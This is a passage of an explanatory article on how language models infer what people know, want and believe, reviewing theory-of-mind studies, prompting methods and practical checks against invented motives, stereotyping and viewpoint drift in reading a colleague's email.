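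The comparison between the fruit and film stories is more damaging. The two problems have the same logical structure, yet GPT-4o's inferences about desires in one barely predicted its inferences about desires in the other (a correlation of 0.18). The correlation was higher for its predictions of actions (0.48) and higher still for its inferences about beliefs (0.78). What it inferred someone wanted therefore depended heavily on whether the story was about fruit or films, which is discouraging for anyone asking it about motives. However, the researchers tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and their method works only on models whose word probabilities are available.

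A user could try a rough version by asking the model how likely a contented colleague would be to send those three sentences, and how likely a resentful one would be. If the two figures are similar but the model still concludes that she is resentful, its conclusion can't be based on what she wrote.

### Keeping track of who knows what

When a model misjudges someone, it may have lost track of what that person knows, or it may have kept track but drawn the wrong conclusion. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, used a game to distinguish these two errors. The model and a teammate play against two opponents. Characters put objects in containers, move them, and walk in and out of the room, and then one player has to name what a container holds. Before that, the model can tell someone what is in the container or ask someone, either of which loses half a point,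 or it can pass without losing any.

In one round, an opponent puts an orange in the bag while the teammate is watching, and the teammate then leaves. Claude Opus 4.6 paid to tell the teammate about the orange when its reasoning was turned off. With reasoning on, it identified that the teammate had already seen the orange, and passed.

Ackerman then replaced the story with a plain list of what each player knew or believed, leaving the rules alone. These are the average scores of seven fairly capable models with reasoning off. A model that always chose the same plausible action would get 50%:

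| What the model has to work out | With the story | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its own information may be out of date | 53% | 92% |
| Whether a teammate's information is out of date | 89% | 98% |
| Whether a teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 97% |
| Whether it is dealing with a teammate or an opponent | 61% | 77% |

The models mostly chose well when given the list, so their main difficulty was tracking rather than choosing. Scores also fell when the story contained more changes in what people knew, but didn't consistently fall when it only contained more events.

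However, when Ackerman simply asked six of these models what the teammate believed was in the container, they were right 99.7% of the time in the rounds where the belief was false. They could work out the belief but often didn't use it when choosing what to do, the same gap as in the SimpleToM stories. This is compatible with Ackerman's explanation, which attributes the errors to weak tracking "in a format necessary to support reasoning". The list also didn't consistently help six of the seven weakest models, which apparently had trouble with the choice as well.

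*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) also found errors that poor tracking of events can't explain. It examined 40 mistakes by a system in which GPT-4o answers from an explicit record of the story's events. The record was wrong in 13 cases, but in the other 27 the model reasoned badly about beliefs despite having a correct record. The system got only about 12% of questions wrong, so these were the hard cases that remained after tracking had mostly succeeded.

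Nested beliefs remain difficult even for recent models. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions in which every layer of belief depends on a different event, so a model can't skip any. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% when the question was about one person's belief and 20.0% when it was four layers deep. People did badly too, although they weren't allowed to reread the stories. When models got a nested question wrong, they had often used the evidence for a shallower one. A user who asks "does she think I'm annoyed with her?" might similarly get an answer about whether she is annoyed.

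The models' difficulty recognizing what they don't know may matter most for confabulation. When asked whether they knew for certain what a container held, the six models Ackerman tested were right only 61.5% of the time without reasoning. To reply that the colleague's message doesn't explain her absence, a model has to recognize that it hasn't been told the reason. Some recent models did as well as people on this part of the game when they could reason first, but that result may not carry over from a game about containers to an email.

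### Attention heads that detect an outdated belief

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal activity of two open-weight models as they answered false-belief questions. They did most of the work on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated some of it on Gemma-2-27B-it. They studied *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier in a text to the point where the model is choosing its next word.

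In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching version, she watches the truck move. The model has to say where Alice would go to find the truck. For each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads in turn, the researchers recorded the head's output on one version, substituted it for the same head's output on the other, and measured how far the answer shifted. The pairs of prompts differed in whether the belief was outdated, in which answer was correct, or in both.

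Two largely separate groups of attention heads mattered. One, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48, responded to whether Alice's belief diverged from the facts. The other, mostly in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. When the divergence and the answer changed together, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects (correlation 0.98).

The first group of heads isn't specific to beliefs. Mostly the same heads mattered when the question was about a photograph taken before the truck moved or, in a computer program, about a copy of a list made before the original changed. When the researchers extracted the "outdated" signal from the photograph prompts and added it to these heads during questions about Alice, it shifted the answers slightly more than the signal from belief prompts did. Signals transferred less well to the photograph and code questions, where they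 had 23% to 68% of the effect of those questions' own signals.

These models were comparing a stored version of something with its current state, which is enough to answer the question without a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds. They weren't just repeating a memorised story about a moved object, since a computer program looks nothing like one. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have a mechanism specific to minds.

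Sahin and colleagues tested two mid-sized models on a simple task, built on three story templates in which one thing changes once. They didn't test desires or intentions, and the finding may not extend to them. The heads respond when a belief differs from a fact in the text. The colleague's message doesn't say why she will be away on Thursday, so it contains no fact that an invented motive could differ from. At most, the same heads might help show whether a model has kept the manager's secret plan separate from what the colleague knows.

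### Could a probe detect an invented motive?

*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) comes closest to a detector, with simple probes trained to separate supported passages from hallucinated ones. On news summaries, a probe reading the model Gemma-2-9B reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. On a set of artificial contradictions, the best score with the same model was 0.70, so success on one kind of text doesn't guarantee success on another. Motives are harder to check than either kind of text, because a probe that flagged everything unstated would reject sound inferences along with invented ones.

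*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes on three models and found that stereotypical conversation topics shifted a model's internal representation of the user's demographic group. For some groups, this happened even when the user had already said they belonged to a different one. Using the same probes to adjust the model's internal activity counteracted the shift. This might help with stereotype substitution, but it addresses which group a model assigns the user to, not its inference about what the user wants.

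Nobody appears to have tested a probe on invented motives. Training one would require many inferred motives that people had labelled as supported or invented. But the three people who judged inferred attributes for Zhang and colleagues often disagreed about much plainer claims, and a probe trained on labels like those would also learn the disagreements.

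## Ways to keep inference tied to the text, and how to check it

Even without a working detector for invented motives, users and developers can ask the question differently and check the answer. Most of the experiments concern how to ask the question, and most of those experiments deal with viewpoint drift.

### Hiding what a character doesn't know

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) splits the question into two prompts, a method called SimToM. The model first reads the story and writes out only the events that a given character knows about. The second prompt contains that shortened story and the question. In one example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, a man swaps it for oat milk without her seeing, and she adds cinnamon. Once the swap is removed, the model has no reason to answer that she thinks she served oat milk.

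SimToM raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on false-belief questions from 41% to 70.5% on BigToM, a set of everyday stories. On ToMi, a set of simpler stories built from templates, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 25.5% to 87.75%. Combining SimToM's two steps in a single prompt worked much less well.

The method can also remove too much. Llama2-7B improved by 23 points on BigToM's false-belief questions, but its accuracy fell from about 60% to 44% on questions where the character had noticed the change. The filtering seems to be the weak step, because GPT-3.5 got 96% of the false-belief questions right when people did the filtering for it.

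*Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) makes the filter more mechanical. In its method, PercepToM, the model lists who perceived the information in each sentence. A simple program then keeps the sentences listed for the character in question, and the model answers from those. PercepToM raised GPT-4o's strictest score on FANToM's false-belief conversations from 1.7% to 56.6%. But on ToMi, it lowered Llama-3-70B's score from 80% to 74%, while a plain instruction to think step by step raised it to 90%.

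Both methods suit stories whose narrator knows everything, because a character's viewpoint is then the full story with some parts removed. A real email usually leaves out most of what the reader wants to know. When Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 hand-picked questions about real-life situations, the model added things. One question, about a blog post, was why the writer's romantic interest hadn't answered a message. GPT-3.5 wrote, in that person's voice, that they might have had "other priorities such as schoolwork". This was correct, and the post had mentioned studying in passing. In another case, the model wrote a detailed viewpoint based on a premise it had made up.

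Wilf and colleagues don't report how often each happened, but the second case is worse than an ordinary invention because the prompt for the second step contains only the rewritten viewpoint. If the first step adds "nobody consulted me" to the colleague's perspective, the second step will treat it as evidence.

### Stating it instead

*PICTURE*, from August 2026, keeps the whole story. It asks the model to reason step by step about what the character does and doesn't know, then to base its answer on that reasoning.

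For the colleague, hiding would mean deleting from the text the manager's plan to cancel the project. Stating would mean keeping the plan in the text and adding "She doesn't know that Thursday's meeting may end the project." Deleting the plan prevents it from influencing the answer, but the model can't recover anything the filter deleted by mistake. With stating, the model can go back to the full text, but the model has to avoid using what she doesn't know.

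Two of the paper's examples show how filtering goes wrong. In one, the baker Amaury takes a jar of raisins, and his assistant accidentally swaps it for sultanas. SimToM's filtered story kept the swap but dropped the sentence saying that Amaury hadn't noticed, so the model answered that Amaury believed the jar held sultanas. In the other, Liam is in the yard with a radish in a crate. After he leaves, somebody moves the radish to a bottle. The filter kept only Liam's arrival and departure. With no mention of the crate, the model chose the bottle.

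The researchers manually checked 50 of GPT-3.5's answers to false-belief questions. With SimToM, the model treated something the character didn't know as known in 18% of them, and something the character did know as unknown in 30%. With the new prompt, the figures were 2% and 6%.

These are GPT-4o's scores on false-belief questions, all from the same paper:

| Prompt | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
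| Question only | 88.6% | 80.2% | 52.5% |
| "Think step by step" | 90.2% | 83.3% | 76.8% |
| PercepToM | 87.5% | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| SimToM | 91.5% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| PICTURE | 96.5% | 90.5% | 91.5% |

The FANToM scores are higher than Jung and colleagues' because each question is scored separately. When the researchers added a filtering step after the reasoning step in their own prompt, GPT-3.5's score on FANToM fell from 58.1% to 34.6%. This is fairly direct evidence that filtering can lower accuracy even after good reasoning.

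Jung and colleagues, however, had found that giving models a correct list of who had perceived each sentence, alongside the full story, hardly helped. On ToMi's false-belief questions, Llama-3-70B got 32% right with the list and 98% after the unperceived sentences were removed. The list probably helped so little because the model still had to infer from the absence of Liam's name beside an event that he didn't know about it. The phrase "Liam does not know that" states this directly. When the *PICTURE* researchers added this phrase to each unseen event in Jung and colleagues' version of ToMi, accuracy on false beliefs rose substantially.

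It's less clear how much the exact instruction matters. On ToMi, telling GPT-3.5 to "completely ignore" what the character thinks raised its false-belief score from 64.6% to 76.7%. The proper prompt raised it to 83.5%, so the "ignore" instruction produced well over half of the same gain. Adding a remark about the weather lowered the score. Much of the benefit may come from mentioning the character's viewpoint at all. Yang and colleagues' next-action scores also rose with an instruction that just said to consider what each character knows.

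The gains were small on questions closer to the colleague's case. GPT-3.5 improved from 62.7% to 65.9% on intentions and from 61.1% to 63.0% on desires, perhaps because false beliefs are rarer in those stories. The newest models in the paper are small open-weight ones such as Gemma 3 12B.

None of these prompts would prevent the boycott story. They deal with what the colleague doesn't know, but the error in the boycott story comes from what the user and the model don't know about her. A prompt to prevent that error would have to ask the model to state what is unknown, for example, "The message doesn't explain why she'll be away."

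### In her shoes

Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (*Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, 2026) wanted a method that also covers desires, intentions and emotions. They wrote the first words of the model's reply ("Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes") and let it continue, rather than giving it an instruction. Llama-3-8B's average score rose from 54.9% to 67.5% on one test and from 49.2% to 59.2% on another. Beginning the reply with "Let's think step by step" produced between half and three-quarters of those gains. With the Sally opening, the much larger Llama-3-70B improved by only about two points on each test.

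Most chatbot users can only type the sentence as an instruction, and that often didn't help. Llama-3-8B did worse with it than with no instruction, and GPT-4o mini's score on the second test fell from 60.2% to 56.3%.

People are also advised to imagine the other person's perspective. In a survey reported in *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018), two-thirds of respondents expected this to make judgments about others more accurate. In 25 experiments, participants judged such things as whether a smile was fake, whether someone was lying, and which activities their partner would enjoy. Imagining the other person's perspective didn't reliably help, and overall it made them slightly less accurate. Doing so tended to make them rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no better.

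A prompt could have the same effect on a model. It may stop the model from giving the reader's view of the draft without bringing its answer any closer to the colleague's view. Shinoda and colleagues' tests can't rule this out, because they always included the right answer among four options.

Their prompts asked for the "most probable" option, which is reasonable when one of the options has to be right. Wilf and colleagues went further and told Llama 2 not to reply that a story didn't give enough information, as it often had. Their step-by-step prompt included a similar instruction. This does little harm if the story contains the answer. But if a user copies the wording and asks, "Is she boycotting the meeting or does she just not care? Don't say there isn't enough information," the model has to over-infer to obey. Asking which reading is more likely got GPT-4 to commit to an answer on the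 faux pas stories, and this wording is safer if the model may also answer that the message doesn't settle it.

### Six checks

The remaining methods examine an answer after the model has given it.

| Check | Best at catching | Can miss | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite the words behind each claim | Invented premises | Viewpoint drift | Some experiments, hard to interpret |
| Delete those words | Claims that don't use the text | Bad inferences from real words | Experiments on drift, otherwise argument |
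| Swap an irrelevant detail | Stereotypes about that detail | Invented motives | Mostly argument |
| List rival readings with probabilities | One story told too confidently | A mistake that all the readings share | Experiments on wording, not on the numbers |
| Repeat the question | Details that came from chance | Stereotypes and drift that recur | Experiments, mostly on questions with known answers |
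| Ask the person | Most wrong guesses | Tact and poor self-knowledge | Direct experiments with people |

The five answers about the colleague are invented, so the results below are what each check should show, not a particular model's output.

### Cite the words, then delete them

The user can ask the model to quote the colleague's exact words next to every claim, including the claims that its conclusion depends on. For "She probably has no serious objection", the model can quote "I've read your draft" and "Happy to go with whatever the team decides". For the boycott story, it can quote "I won't be at Thursday's meeting", but it has no quote to support "nobody consulted her". The answer about women softening criticism is based only on the pronoun "she", which comes from the user's question.

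The answer that she doesn't mind if the project dies would pass because its quotations are real, though its mistake is to assume that she has heard about the manager's plan. An overstatement such as "she loves it" could also pass by quoting "happy". A model may also choose its quotations after settling on an answer, much as the models in Mirtaheri and Belkin's hint experiments gave reasons that left out the hint. The low error rate that Sun and colleagues found for listed inferences is encouraging, but their request for a list differed from their other requests in more than the evidence links.

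A user can check whether the answer depends on the words it quotes by deleting them and asking again. Without "Happy to go with whatever the team decides", the message is rather cold, and a model that based its answer on the message should become less sure that she has no serious objection. If its confidence doesn't change, it was probably relying on what colleagues are usually like. The answer about women would stay the same even if the user deleted all three sentences.

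The boycott story would pass this test even though her words don't support it, because it disappears when the sentence about Thursday is removed.

Deletion works better against drift. If the user removes the manager's plan from the chat and the answer about the dying project disappears, that answer had used something the colleague didn't know. Jung and colleagues' results support this use: removing what a character hadn't perceived changed many answers from wrong to right. The case for using deletion to judge whether a motive has support rests on argument rather than experimental results. It is weaker because deleting a sentence produces a different message with implications of its own. For example, a colleague who has received a draft and writes back only "I won't be at Thursday's meeting" seems to be deliberately avoiding any mention of the draft.

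### Swap an irrelevant detail

Here the user changes "she" to "he" and asks again. An inference supported by the text should stay the same. The line about women no longer applies, and if the model now writes that men tend to be direct, so he must mean what he wrote, it was clearly basing its inference on the pronoun both times. The user could also change the colleague's department from finance to design, unless the draft is a budget, because then her job is relevant.

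A model's answers vary even when the text stays the same, so one changed answer is weak evidence, and the user should ask about each version several times. The boycott story would probably still appear after the swap, with a resentful man in place of a resentful woman. So would a generalization that covers both versions, such as "people who skip meetings are unhappy".

Jiang and Ferraro's results with renamed television characters show that swapping a detail can reveal how much it matters, but not why. A claim that changes after a swap may also still be true. Eyal and colleagues point out that stereotypes about age are often fairly accurate, so a person who stops using them may judge an older stranger less accurately. If changing "she" to "he" changes the answer, the original answer was about women in general, and the user should give it only as much weight as a generalization about women.

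### List the rivals, and ask again

For the next check, the user asks the model for several explanations of the colleague's absence, with probabilities that add up to 100%. The model might reasonably give 80% to another commitment, 12% to her thinking that the meeting doesn't need her, 4% to a protest and 4% to something else. These figures are made up, but the 4% for a protest matches the earlier calculation for the full boycott story. After giving a protest such a low probability, the model is less likely to advise the user on handling her resentment.

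Fong and colleagues' results suggest that asking for a list does restrain models, which committed themselves much less than when asked what they thought. The confidence levels models state are less reliable, because a model can report high confidence in a poor guess, as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did in Creanga and Dinu's experiment.

Every explanation in a list can also contain the same mistake. A model asked why the colleague doesn't mind the project dying might suggest that she is exhausted, has a new job or dislikes the manager. All three explanations assume that she knows the project might die.

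The easiest check is to ask the same question several times, in a new chat each time. If its earlier answer is in the chat, the model may simply repeat it. If the model explains someone's absence as a protest in one chat, a holiday in the next and a sick child in the third, it has no basis for any of them. Only differences in meaning count, since "probably fine with it" and "unlikely to object" are the same answer.

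Agreement among a model's repeated answers is much weaker evidence. Wilf and colleagues tried *self-consistency*, which samples several lines of reasoning and takes the most common answer. GPT-3.5 scored 33.5% with it and 34.0% with a single line of reasoning on ToMi's false-belief questions, and 54.75% and 56.25% on BigToM. Voting can't help when most of the answers contain the same mistake. A model could write in ten chats out of ten that women soften criticism, or write each time as if the colleague had heard about the manager's plan.

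Changing to another company's model doesn't fully solve this. All six models whose answers Yang and colleagues printed pressed the alien button twice.

### Ask her

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner about it. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. In each couple, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever method they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

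| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about all 20 statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

The drop from 4.90 to 3.95 could be chance, but people who had imagined their partner's day also made predictions that were further from the truth on average, and that difference was statistically reliable. People who had asked about half of the statements improved only on that half.

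People who asked had just heard the answers, but in conversation, and they had to turn a remark such as "I suppose so" into a number. That may be why their scores look low. The last column should worry a chatbot's user more. People who had imagined felt about as well informed as people who had asked, so a user's feeling of understanding the colleague is not evidence that they do.

The user could ask the colleague, "Is there anything in the draft you'd change before the team decides?" A tactful person can answer that more easily than "Do you object to it?" The user shouldn't ask whether she'd mind if the project ended, because that would give away the manager's plan. Her reply could still mislead, because people may not tell the truth or know their own minds. Eyal and colleagues accept this and recommend making it easy for the person to answer honestly.

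Asking once may also improve later guesses. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, participants who knew more than the reader of a message judged whether that reader would notice the writer's sarcasm. After feedback on how readers had taken such messages, they were less likely to assume that others would notice it too. Eyal and colleagues found no such improvement in later guesses, but they had chosen statements unrelated to one another. If the colleague explains that she never comments on drafts by email, the user will understand her next three-sentence message much better.

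### When the model asks the questions

A chatbot usually can't ask the colleague, but it can ask the user. The most useful question here is probably "What had you asked her?", because the answer determines how much her silence about the draft's quality means. The model could also ask whether anyone had consulted her, since the answer would support or remove a premise of the boycott story.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models decide when to ask a question and when to stop. Each ambiguous request had several possible meanings, and GPT-5 Nano played a user who meant one of them. The model being tested could ask up to five questions before answering. Across 16 model settings, models settled on the right meaning in 39% to 84% of conversations.

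The model ranked last, K2-V2, used almost no questioning turns, while the model ranked first, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 1.4. K2Think V2, which is related to K2-V2, averaged 4.1 and was right 74% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash was right about as often with an average of just over one. When the user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash took nearly twice as many turns and was right slightly less often.

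The number of questions a model asks also shows little about what they are for. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), three open-weight models had to deal with a plan that didn't match a person's goals. They averaged two, four and six questions, mostly about how the plan fitted the goals rather than what the goals were. A chatbot could similarly ask the user whether the reply to the colleague should be formal or friendly without ever asking what she was replying to.

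Training can improve how models ask for missing information. *When and What to Ask* (2026) turns ordinary question sets into conversations in which the model has to ask for what it needs, and reports that training on these conversations improved both the questions and the final answers. It also warns that a model that accepts a user's mistaken statement may reinforce the mistake. "She's boycotting the meeting" could be such a statement.

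These experiments are about what the user means, which the user knows. The user may be able to describe the background to the colleague's opinion, but can't say for certain what she thinks. After asking the user a question or two, the model may do best to offer a cautious interpretation and suggest asking her.

### Labels for stored claims

An assistant with memory could keep its reading of the colleague long after the user has forgotten her message. A *provenance label* records where a stored claim came from. Sun and colleagues suggest marking each entry as stated, inferred or unsupported. For claims about a third person, the label should also record whose statement it was:

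| Stored claim | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| She won't be at Thursday's meeting. | Stated by her | "I won't be at Thursday's meeting" |
| She probably has no serious objection to the draft. | Inferred | "Happy to go with whatever the team decides", and the assumption that people with serious complaints usually mention them |
| The user thinks she is boycotting the meeting. | Stated by the user | The user's question |
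| She resents not being consulted. | Unsupported | None, so the assistant shouldn't store it |

The third row's wording keeps the assistant from recording the user's suspicion as a fact about the colleague. The quotation in the second row would show the user what the inference was based on, and the assistant could drop the inference if the colleague later wrote that she had concerns. Quotations would also have helped the participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study whose pasted job description was treated as a fact about them, by showing that the words came from an advertisement.

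The case for these labels so far rests only on argument, and the self-audits give a reason for caution. If the assistant assigns the labels itself, a lenient model will mark too few claims as unsupported, as Qwen3-8B did. A program could at least check that each quotation appears in the original message and that the colleague wrote it, but not whether the quotation supports the claim.

An assistant also has to keep the label when it rewrites a memory entry. In Sun and colleagues' memory pilot, GPT-5.4-nano replaced most of its entries at every update. If an assistant shortens "probably has no serious objection (inferred)" to "supports the draft", the next conversation will start from an opinion the colleague never gave.
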